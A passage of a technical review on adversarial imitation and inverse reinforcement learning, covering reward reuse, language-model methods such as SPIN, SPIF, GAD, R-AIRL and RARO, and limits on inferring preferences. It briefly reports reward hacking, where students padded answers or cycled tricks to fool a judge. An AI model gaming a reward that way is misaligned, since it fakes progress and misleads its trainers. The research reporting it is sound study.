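Chen and colleagues reproduced ML-IRL's good results but not f-IRL's, although they used the same demonstrations and mostly the original settings. But they standardised the batch sizes and the amount of training, which may have put f-IRL at a disadvantage. In three mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, ML-IRL failed too, while PIRO reached between about a third and three quarters of the expert's score.

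We can learn little about retraining from these scores, because every policy learned while its reward was still changing. There is less evidence that PIRO's reward works for a new policy. Chen and colleagues added wind to a spacecraft-landing game and trained a new policy on the reward learned without wind. The policy usually landed but sometimes failed, and they show example runs instead of reporting a success rate.

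### More retraining tests in 2025 and 2026

Retraining can also fail with rewards learned from human feedback. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites 2023 work by McKinney and colleagues, who found that such rewards, when learned during training, can fail to train a new policy that starts from a different random seed. The 2025 paper's method adds a learned correction to an existing reward. The corrected rewards mostly worked for new policies, even when training lasted longer than it had during reward learning.

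The exception was a blood glucose monitoring task, where performance got worse when the new policy trained for much longer than the original one. The paper recommends retraining for the same number of steps as reward learning took. This is sensible, but anyone who uses the reward then also needs to know that number.

*IR³* (2026) reported a better result with a language model. It used contrastive inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct the reward a model had been trained on, then used the reconstructed reward to train a copy of the model as it was before that training. The copy regained 96–99% of the original improvement. This is an easier test than starting from random weights, because the copy began from the same model as the original and so had less opportunity to reach behaviour for which the reward was unreliable.

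## What happens when the players are language models?

Since 2024, researchers have applied adversarial imitation learning to large language models. The policy is a model that writes answers, the demonstrations are reference answers from people or a stronger model, and the reward player learns to tell the policy's answers from the reference answers. A few groups have also used the learned reward after training, mostly to choose among several answers.

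### Translating the game

A language model writes one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the text. Practice therefore takes computing time but does not wear out a robot. Behavioural cloning corresponds to *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains the model to make each token of the reference answers more probable.

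If we treat a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action, every episode lasts one step. The expert and the learner receive the same prompts, so the density ratio is $\pi_E(y|x)/\pi(y|x)$. In AIRL, the ideal $f$ then equals $\log\pi_E$ throughout training, because the term for differences in visited states disappears.

The policy update becomes simpler too. A common method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. It needs no critic, so there are no value estimates to lag behind the changing reward. Adding a constant to every answer's reward does not change the update, so the reward's sign no longer favours long or short episodes.

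The difficulty lies in the discriminator's task. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{1500}$ possible 300-token answers, and the data usually contain one reference answer per prompt. The learner almost never reproduces it word for word. A flexible discriminator can still tell the two apart by length, layout or favourite phrases even when the learner's answers are just as good. Some reference answers are also no better than what the model already writes, so a reward that ranks them higher gives the model a misleading training signal.

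### A reward made from two versions of a model

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, a method that avoids a separate discriminator. SPIN starts from a supervised fine-tuned model. In each round, the current model $\pi_k$ writes an answer $y'$ to every prompt in the dataset. The reward player looks for a reward $r$ that scores the reference answer $y$ above $y'$, and the policy player maximises that reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from $\pi_k$.

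The policy player's best response is $\pi_{k+1}\propto\pi_k\,e^{r/\beta}$. Read backwards, this gives the reward in terms of the new model and the previous one:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{k+1}(y|x)}{\pi_k(y|x)},$$

up to a constant that depends only on the prompt and cancels when we compare two answers to it. SPIN therefore trains the new model directly, by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}\big)\Big].$$

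One network serves as both policy and reward, as in IQ-Learn, and ASAF had similarly built its discriminator from two policies. Chen and colleagues chose this logistic loss because a plain difference would keep rewarding the model for pushing $r(x,y')$ towards minus infinity.

In the two-action example, suppose the model starts at $x=0.5$, the expert is at 0.8, and $\beta=2$. If each round reaches the exact minimum, $x$ moves to 0.67, then 0.74, then 0.77. The reward for action 1 exceeds the reward for action 2 by 1.39 in the first round, 0.69 in the second and 0.35 in the third. Once the model matches the data, the new and previous versions are identical and the reward is zero for every answer.

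Chen and colleagues tested SPIN on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 conversations from the dataset on which the model had already been fine-tuned. Its average score on a leaderboard of standard tests rose from 58.14 to 63.16, whereas further supervised fine-tuning either brought no gain or lowered the score. SPIN's result was comparable to that of a model trained on an extra 62,000 preference judgements.

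### Self-play as adversarial imitation

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, showed that SPIN belongs to the same family as GAIL. They write the game as

$$\max_r\;\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_E}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big)-\psi(r)\Big],$$

where $\psi$ is a penalty on the reward, as in Ho and Ermon's derivation, and $\sigma$ is an increasing function (here not necessarily the S-curve). Different choices give different algorithms:

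| Method | $\sigma(t)$ | Penalty $\psi(r)$ | Measure of mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SPIN | $t$ | None while $r$ is between $-R$ and $R$ | Total variation |
| SPIN | $-\log(1+e^{-t})$ | None while $r$ is between $-R$ and $R$ | KL |
| GAIL | $t$ | The classifier penalty | Jensen–Shannon |
| IQ-Learn | $t$ | Average $r^2$ on expert data | Chi-squared |
| SPIF (Li and colleagues) | $t$ | Average $r^2$ on expert and learner data | Mixed chi-squared |

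The framework also covers some methods that learn from a preference judge. These methods split the model's own answers into two weighted sets based on how likely the judge is to prefer each answer, then train the model to imitate the preferred set.

In SPIN, when $\beta$ is at least 1, each exact round reduces the KL divergence from the data to at most $1-1/\beta$ of its previous value. When $\beta$ is below 1, a round can overshoot. In the two-action example, when $\beta$ is below 0.5, each exact round overshoots by more than the last.

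Li and colleagues also bound the duality gap of the average policy and average reward. If rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$ and both players take mirror-descent steps for $K$ rounds, the gap is at most of order

$$\frac{(D+B)R^2}{\sqrt K},$$

where $D$ and $B$ limit how far the best policy and the best reward can be from the players' choices. The proof adds the two players' regrets, as in the averaging theorem. The average policy is easier to compute here than in a control task, because every version of the model sees every prompt equally often, so we can average their answer probabilities directly.

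The theorem has little bearing on SPIN as people use it. It assumes $\sigma(t)=t$ instead of the logistic form, and it covers the average model, whereas users keep the last one, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Their main experiments also run for only three rounds, and going from one round to three lowers $1/\sqrt K$ only from 1 to 0.58.

Nothing in SPIN limits the size of the reward $r$, because the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers grows. $R$ can therefore be arbitrarily large, which makes the bound uninformative. The $R^2$ exaggerates the problem, though. Part of it comes from the choice of units, since multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the gap by 10 without changing any behaviour. Choosing step sizes based on $R$ would reduce the dependence from $R^2$ to $R$.

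Their remedy is the mixed chi-squared penalty, $\tfrac c2\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^2]\big)$. The best reward is then

$$r^*(x,y)=\frac1c\cdot\frac{\pi_E(y|x)-\pi(y|x)}{\pi_E(y|x)+\pi(y|x)}=\frac{2D^*-1}{c},$$

where $D^*$ is the ideal discriminator, so the reward always lies between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. The resulting algorithm, SPIF, keeps SPIN's formula for the reward but fits it by least squares, with a target of $1/c$ for reference answers and $-1/c$ for the previous model's answers. A further term discourages large changes from one round to the next.

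Li and colleagues trained three models on 50,000 conversations and tested them on four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Averaging the four scores after three rounds gives these results (SPACE is another attempt to stabilise SPIN):

| Model | Start | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
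| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIF's lead over supervised fine-tuning is consistent but modest, at 0.7 to 1.8 points. SPIN's lead is close to zero. Its original experiments showed a five-point gain, but they used a different starting model and different tests. On grade-school mathematics problems, SPIF raised Qwen3-4B's score from 84.9% to 88.6%, while SPIN raised it to 86.3%.

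The evidence on stability is stronger. The size of SPIN's gradient fell from near 10,000 to about 0.0001, while SPIF's mostly stayed between 10 and 100. Both a larger and a smaller limit on the reward gave worse scores than $c=2$. The gains levelled off after the third of six rounds, as one would expect from imitation, since the model can't get closer to the data than matching it exactly.

Li and colleagues did not reuse the reward, and doing so would have gained them little. The rewards from successive rounds add up to $\beta\log(\pi_K/\pi_1)$, where $\pi_1$ is the first model and $\pi_K$ is the final one. Retraining the first model on that total, with the same KL penalty, would reproduce the final model.

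### Imitating a teacher from its text alone

Companies that sell access to a model often reveal only its text and not its token probabilities. The usual way to copy such a *teacher* is supervised fine-tuning on its answers. In generative adversarial distillation (GAD), Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, add a discriminator that gives each answer a score $s$. It learns by minimising

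$$-\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(y_{\text{teacher}})-s(y_{\text{student}}))}},$$

so it only has to rank two answers to the same prompt. The student learns by GRPO, with $s$ as its reward.

GPT-5-Chat was the teacher, the training prompts were 200,000 from real conversations, and GPT-4o graded the answers. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 with GAD, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. GAD beat supervised fine-tuning for all five students on all four sets of test prompts. Human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison, and preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time.

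Length may explain part of the lead. On the main test set, the largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD training, compared with 322 before training and 329 for the teacher. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may favour longer answers. For each student, Ye and colleagues picked the version with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers were of acceptable length, so the published results exclude versions that had become too wordy.

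Ye and colleagues also tested what happens when the reward stops changing. They trained a discriminator on answers from a student that had been through only supervised fine-tuning, froze it, and used it to train that student further. After about 300 steps, the student was *reward hacking*, raising its score without improving its answers. It wrote answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far longer than the teacher's. They saw no such collapse over the rest of training when the discriminator kept learning.

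This is the closest any of these studies comes to retraining, but the frozen discriminator was trained only on the policy's early answers and was not the final one from GAD. The experiment therefore shows that an early discriminator does not remain a useful reward as training continues, as in control tasks. Whether the final discriminator would do better is untested.

GAD also depends on keeping the players evenly matched, so both start with an epoch of warm-up. For the student with 7 billion parameters, leaving out the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, about the same as supervised fine-tuning. Using a discriminator larger than the student did not help. *SODA* (2026), a later method for the same problem, lists the warm-up as a requirement of GAD. *TAD* (2026) applies a related idea to robot policies built on vision-language models, learning its reward from features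 of the robot's behaviour. It has no separate warm-up for the discriminator, and its student starts from demonstrations other than those it then learns to match, so the discriminator may easily tell the student's behaviour from the target demonstrations at first.

### Rewards for reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a program can check the answer, reinforcement learning can use that check as the reward. Two methods from 2025 try to replace the checker with a reward learned from demonstrations.

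*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a method called R-AIRL. A discriminator gives each token a probability $D$, and the reward is the logit of $D$, as in AIRL. But the formula for $D$ does not include the policy's probability, so AIRL's derivation of a reusable reward does not apply.

The labels also differ from those in the usual game. The positive examples are the expert's reasoning plus any reasoning by the learner that reaches the expert's final answer. The negative examples are the learner's other attempts plus expert reasoning with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a flipped plus sign. On a mathematics problem with one right answer, agreeing with the expert is nearly the same as being correct, so the demonstrations also serve as an answer key. In one test, accuracy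 was 31% with labels that didn't depend on the final answer and 56% with labels that did.

This labelling also prevents the reward from becoming flat. A learner that always reasons correctly supplies only positive examples, but the discriminator still learns what errors look like from the corrupted expert reasoning.

To stabilise training, R-AIRL stores the 50 most recent batches, updates the discriminator three times per policy update and limits the size of each token's reward. The limit seems unimportant, because accuracy with a smaller model ranged from 52% to 58% across six settings, and the setting with no limit was among the best.

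The table compares single-answer accuracy for the version that judges only the last token:

| Task | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| Mixed university subjects | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
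| | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| Medical questions | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

R-AIRL does better in seven of the nine cases, but only the gains in mathematics are large compared with the margins of error. Judging every token was less reliable and lowered Qwen2.5-7B's mathematics score to 38.4%. In such runs, the learned reward could rise, or the discriminator's accuracy could fall towards 50%, without any lasting gain in correct answers, even though either change alone would have looked like successful imitation.

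*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses demonstrations that contain only answers. This makes supervised fine-tuning difficult, because a model can reach the same answer through countless lines of reasoning, and the answer's probability is a sum over all of them. The game avoids this sum because it needs only samples.

RARO uses one language model as both policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic (here a judge of answers, not a value estimator) is given the expert's answer and the policy's in either order, reasons about them in writing, and then picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematical tasks, the critic receives a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0.55 for a tie, so it should pick an answer only when its chance of being right is above 55%. The policy receives 1 when the critic picks its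 answer and 0.6 for a tie. The two rewards therefore add up to 1.15 for a tie and 1 otherwise, so the game is no longer zero-sum and the usual equilibrium results do not directly apply. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time.

The experiments used three tasks. In Countdown, the model combines four numbers to make 24, with GPT-5's solutions as demonstrations. DeepMath is a collection of harder mathematics problems. In the third task, the model writes a poem on a requested theme, and GPT-5 judges whether it is better than a published poem on the same theme.

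| Task | Model size | Supervised fine-tuning | Best method without a checker, other than RARO | RARO | Training with a checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the published poem | 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

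RARO normally draws half of the critic's examples from a store of old answers. When this store was removed, the policy hacked the reward by cycling through a fixed set of tricks, returning to each after the critic could no longer detect it. After about 300 steps, the critic's reward swung sharply, and eventually the critic labeled everything a tie. Accuracy on DeepMath with the smaller model fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, no better than supervised fine-tuning. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with the store in place, although quality rose overall.

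RARO also needs more training steps than reinforcement learning with a checker, and each step takes 15–32% longer.

### Choosing among answers

Both studies used the final, frozen reward to choose among answers, which is a less demanding test than training a fresh model on it. Picking the best of 16 samples can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely, so a trick that earns an undeserved high reward but appears in only one in a million answers remains very rare. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can turn the same trick into the model's usual answer.

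Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers under R-AIRL's reward beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the model that had fallen to 38.4%, so its reward still contained useful information that the policy had not learned.

But random choice is a weak baseline. Fanconi and colleagues also compared the reward with majority voting, which picks the most common final answer and needs no reward. With 16 mathematics answers to choose from, generated by Qwen2.5-7B after supervised fine-tuning, selecting by reward gained 11.3 points over random choice, majority voting gained 15.6, and voting weighted by the reward gained 16.4. With only two answers, where voting can hardly help, selecting by reward gained 6.0 points.

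The rewards also worked on answers from a model they were not trained with. Rewards learned with two other models, on all three tasks, improved the choice among Qwen2.5-7B's answers in all 18 combinations, by 1.9 to 13 points. This is a limited kind of transfer, because the rewards only ranked ordinary answers and were not tested against a policy trained to exploit them.

R-AIRL's token rewards can also help find mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into correct mathematical reasoning and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. For Llama3.1-8B, the drop came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, about 54 percentage points above chance. But the discriminator's training data contained the same kinds of errors, so natural mistakes may be harder to locate.

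RARO's critic can run a knockout tournament, comparing answers in pairs with four votes per pair. With 16 answers, accuracy on DeepMath rose from 57.8% to 68.4% for the largest model and from 41.6% to 53.6% for the smallest. The critic had trained on pairs with one expert answer, but it could also rank two answers by the policy. In mathematics, a critic that reasons can solve the problem itself, which may explain some of this ability.

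Poetry has no such shortcut, and there the tournament left the largest model's win rate at 25%. Cai and colleagues add that the critic may choose very different answers at different points in training, so the ranking can depend on when training stopped.

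## What can such a reward reveal about what the demonstrator wants?

Even with unlimited demonstrations, a policy that matches the expert exactly, and an entropy term that keeps the reward from becoming constant, the game does not single out one reward. Its payoff is the difference between the expert's expected return and the policy's, and potential-based shaping changes both returns by the same amount.

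### One free number per state

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits an expert who maximises return plus entropy. Pick any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward then makes the expert's policy optimal and gives each state the value $v(s)$:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi_E(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')].$$

With 100 states and 4 actions, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The expert's policy provides only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 100, one per state, can take any value. Setting them all to zero gives the reward $\lambda\log\pi_E$, which only trains a new learner to copy the expert.

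An expert who never randomises reveals even less. The log is the same whether a driver who always avoids tunnels finds them slightly slow or terrifying. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that for such an expert $v$ can again be chosen freely, and each action the expert avoids can be worse by any amount. Rewards with quite different meanings can also fit the same log equally well. If every tunnel in the city has a toll, for example, the driver may dislike tunnels or tolls.

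### Three uses for a reward

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. Skalse and colleagues propose that it is harmless for a given use if every reward that fits the data gives the same answer.

Imitating the expert in the same environment passes the test, since the expert's policy is the best response to every reward in the formula above. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that, for this purpose, the inferred preferences need not be the demonstrator's real ones.

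Predicting what the expert would do in a changed environment requires more, because a shaping term that cancels under the old dynamics may not cancel under the new ones. Economists call a version of this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people change their decision rules when government policy changes. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars so heavily that past data provide little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a study that estimated car buyers' preferences and used them to simulate other tax rates. Some predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data, so making them doesn't require knowing the full reward.

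Stating what the expert values is harder still, because even perfect predictions of the expert's behavior don't separate what the expert wants from what it does by mistake.

### Watching the expert under other conditions

The ambiguity shrinks if we can observe the same preferences under different conditions. Suppose a driver chooses between roads A and B. Compared with B, choosing A changes the reward by $x$ at the first step and by $y$ at the second, after which the trip ends. With $\lambda=1$, the log-odds of choosing A are $x+\gamma y$. A driver with $\gamma=0.9$ picks A on 73% of days, so the log-odds are about 1. Both $x=1$, $y=0$ and $x=0.1$, $y=1$ fit this. A second driver has the same reward but cares less about the future, with $\gamma=0.5$, and picks A on 65% of days, for log-odds of about 0.6. Only $x=0.1$, $y=1$ fits both drivers.

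Cao and colleagues prove that experts' policies under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of dynamics, generally determine the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also finds that experts' policies alone always leave one degree of freedom in the reward. These results hold when the experts share one reward and maximise return plus entropy.

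In practice, the closer the discount factors are, the more an error in the log-odds changes the estimate of $y$. In the example, an error of 0.01 in one of the log-odds changes the estimate by 0.025. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the same error would change it by 1.

A deadline can replace the second environment. As time runs out, the future matters less to the expert's choices, much as it does with a lower discount factor. Cao and colleagues show that this can be enough to identify a reward that stays the same over time, if we know the reward at the end. For example, a deadline of $d+1$ steps is long enough if the dynamics are deterministic, the expert can wait in the starting state, and every other state is at most $d$ steps away.

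If the researcher can choose the environments, a few may be enough. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm that recovers as much of the reward as is theoretically possible, using only a logarithmic number of experiments. But adversarial imitation usually starts from demonstrations someone has already recorded, often in a single environment.

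Rewards that depend on the next state are especially ambiguous. Suppose a turn leads to a clear road half the time and a traffic jam the other half. Rewards of 2 for the clear road and 0 for the jam average 1, and so do rewards of −10 and 12, so both pairs explain the same driving. If the jam disappears, the turn is worth 2 under the first pair and −10 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the dynamics change, the average reward for an action can take any value without contradicting the original demonstrations. This result doesn't apply to AIRL's transfer theorem, which assumes that the reward depends only on the current state.

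### The economists' version

Economists have studied the same problem since the 1980s under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. Their standard model gives the same formula for action probabilities as maximum causal entropy, but Rawat and Rust point out that the two fields interpret it differently. In inverse reinforcement learning, a driver who takes the motorway on 80% of days has some preference for randomness. In the economists' model, the driver makes the best choice every day, but for reasons the observer can't fully see, such as an errand on the way. The data can't distinguish these interpretations, even though they attribute different preferences to the driver.

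To identify the reward, economists often assume that they know its value for one "anchor" action in each state, which supplies the missing number for that state. Rawat and Rust warn that a model with the wrong anchor still fits the observed behaviour perfectly but can predict the wrong response to a change.

Sometimes one action provides a natural anchor for the reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang that used AIRL to model readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each episode whether to continue. The study set both the reward for quitting and the value of having quit to zero. The researchers could then separate a reader's enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of later ones, even though the reward depends on the action. This allowed them to simulate other ways of charging for episodes.

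Rawat and Rust criticise GAIL's reward as a basis for such predictions. The reward reflects how often the expert and the learner visit each state-action pair, so it depends on the dynamics of the training environment. This criticism is correct until the learner's frequencies match the expert's. The reward then becomes constant, which is no more useful for prediction. They cite the AIRL experiment with the disabled ant as an illustration, but that experiment tested GAIL's old policy rather than its reward.

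Rawat and Rust are more positive about the discriminator as a statistical tool. Economists often estimate a model by simulating it and adjusting its parameters until selected moments of the simulated data match the real ones. They have to choose the moments and how much weight to give each. Rawat and Rust report that Tetsuya Kaji, Elena Manresa and Guillaume Pouliot proved in 2023 that, with enough data, a logistic discriminator in effect selects and weights the moments, giving the most weight to the most informative ones. If the model is correct, the resulting estimates are as precise as any standard method can achieve.

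This supports using a discriminator to find a reward, but not as the reward itself. In the economists' setting, the parameters of interest belong to the simulated decision-maker, and the discriminator only measures how far the simulation is from the data. f-IRL similarly keeps the reward separate from the discriminator. No choice of moments can distinguish two rewards that produce identical behaviour, because every moment of that behaviour is the same under both.

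### A habit that looks like a preference

So far we have assumed that the expert maximizes the reward, apart from some randomness. Suppose instead that a driver wants only to get home quickly. Turning left at a certain junction takes 10 minutes and turning right takes 15, but the right turn leads past a former workplace, and the driver turns right out of habit on 80% of days. The driver's choices elsewhere in the city show that each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.2, so the five extra minutes make the reward for turning right 1 lower than for turning left.

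A standard model with $\lambda=1$ infers from the 80% that the right turn is *better* by $\ln4\approx1.39$. To reconcile this with the five lost minutes, it has to give the old road a bonus of 2.39. It has read the habit as a fondness for the road worth about 12 minutes a day. But other explanations fit equally well:

| Explanation | Reward for right minus left | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|---|
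| Likes the old road | 1.39 | Favours higher rewards, with some randomness |
| Wants to get home, but has a habit | −1 | The same, but habit adds 2.39 to the right turn |
| Dislikes the old road and likes delay | −1.39 | Favours *lower* rewards, with some randomness |
| Does not care | 0 | Turns right on 80% of days whatever the reward |

Any of these explanations is good enough for imitation, and the first two can also make the same predictions. For example, if roadworks add 6 minutes to the right-hand route, both predict a right turn on 55% of days, provided the habit keeps its strength. But a car that serves the driver should turn right under the first explanation and left under the second.

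Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) turn this problem into a general argument in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person by a reward $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a function that turns any reward into a policy and so contains all the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy $\pi=p(R)$. For any reward, some planner produces the observed policy, such as one that ignores the reward and always outputs $\pi$. Observing the person in more environments doesn't help, because the argument already assumes the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

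Preferring simple explanations does not rule out strange ones if simplicity is measured, as Armstrong and Mindermann measure it, by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward. Some of the worst explanations are then among the simplest. One combines a reward of zero with the planner that always outputs $\pi$. Another combines a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else with a planner that chooses the action with the highest immediate reward. Describing either pair takes little more than describing $\pi$ itself.

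A realistic account should take a longer program, since it has to specify the person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a conjecture and offer only qualitative arguments for it. But simplicity fails even without this conjecture. For any realistic pair of planner and reward, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives, and the policy stays the same. The program becomes only slightly longer, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer what a person wants over its exact opposite.

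### How wrong can the model of the driver be?

In practice, researchers assume a single planner, which is at best approximately right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask which errors in this assumption still let researchers infer a reward with the correct optimal policies.

If the method assumes perfectly optimal behaviour, any error in that assumption can make the inferred reward wrong. A more forgiving assumption is *Boltzmann rationality*, under which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. The inferred reward then has the right optimal policies as long as the person takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of mistakes. If a driver mistakenly turns right at the junction on 30% of days, the method still infers the correct preference there, but at 80%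 it infers the opposite. Under the maximum causal entropy model, the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly if the entropy weight $\lambda$ is wrong, but no other error in the model preserves that ranking.

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that even a small error in either can do a great deal of harm, although its authors had presumed in 2022 that it would do little. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. However small the error, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be within a distance of less than 0.5 from the true one.

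A wrong discount factor can distort the learned reward through shaping. Suppose the expert's discount factor is 0.98 but the method assumes 0.99. The method may then add a shaping term $0.99\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state, without affecting its fit to the data. Under the expert's real discount factor, only $0.98\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ cancels, which leaves $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. If $\Phi$ is 1,000 in some state, the learned reward includes an extra 10 for going there.

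Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred ranking of the actions. In the two-action example with $\lambda=1$, a reward difference of 0.01 gives action 1 a probability of 50.25%, and a difference of −0.01 gives 49.75%, so an error of half a percentage point can change which action appears better.

These are worst cases, and some are less serious than they seem. The distance measure doesn't account for the strength of a preference, so reversing the order of two nearly equal options counts as a complete failure. The discount example needs an enormous shaping term, which a limit on reward size would exclude. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of allowed rewards as one remedy, but that set must still include the true reward.

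### Adding assumptions or other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the problem is hopeless, since people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. They argue that people must therefore share assumptions that cannot be learned from behaviour alone, and that a machine would need some of these too.

One approach is to model particular biases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning. At the junction, a model might assume that habits strengthen with repetition while likings are there from the start. A driver's first few trips past the workplace would then help separate habit from liking, but only if the assumption is true.

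Another approach is to assume that the reward is known and infer the demonstrator's mistakes. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players that assumed servers wanted to win the game and attributed their poor choices of serve direction to wrong beliefs about the chances of winning. The assumption is plausible for professional sport, but it means the method can't reveal anything about what the players want.

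Field experiments can test whether a model predicts well. Rawat and Rust cite a 2006 study by Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin in which a model that used only control-group data accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is good evidence for using such models to predict, but the test could not distinguish a habit from a liking if both would lead to the same change.

Other kinds of data can reveal what demonstrations leave unclear. If we ask the driver to choose between arriving home in 10 minutes and in 15, the answer may expose the habit. Skalse and colleagues show that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity when each settles something the other leaves open. In their model of noisy comparisons, people contradict themselves more often when two options are close in value, so slightly inconsistent answers can reveal more than perfectly consistent ones.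 These inferences assume that we know how people's answers relate to their wishes.

Looking at how a decision was made may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has strong cards, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want Bob to win and expect him to because he seems confident. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could read its code to see whether it had estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. But this works only if the variables in the code are named accurately, and a human brain has no such labels.
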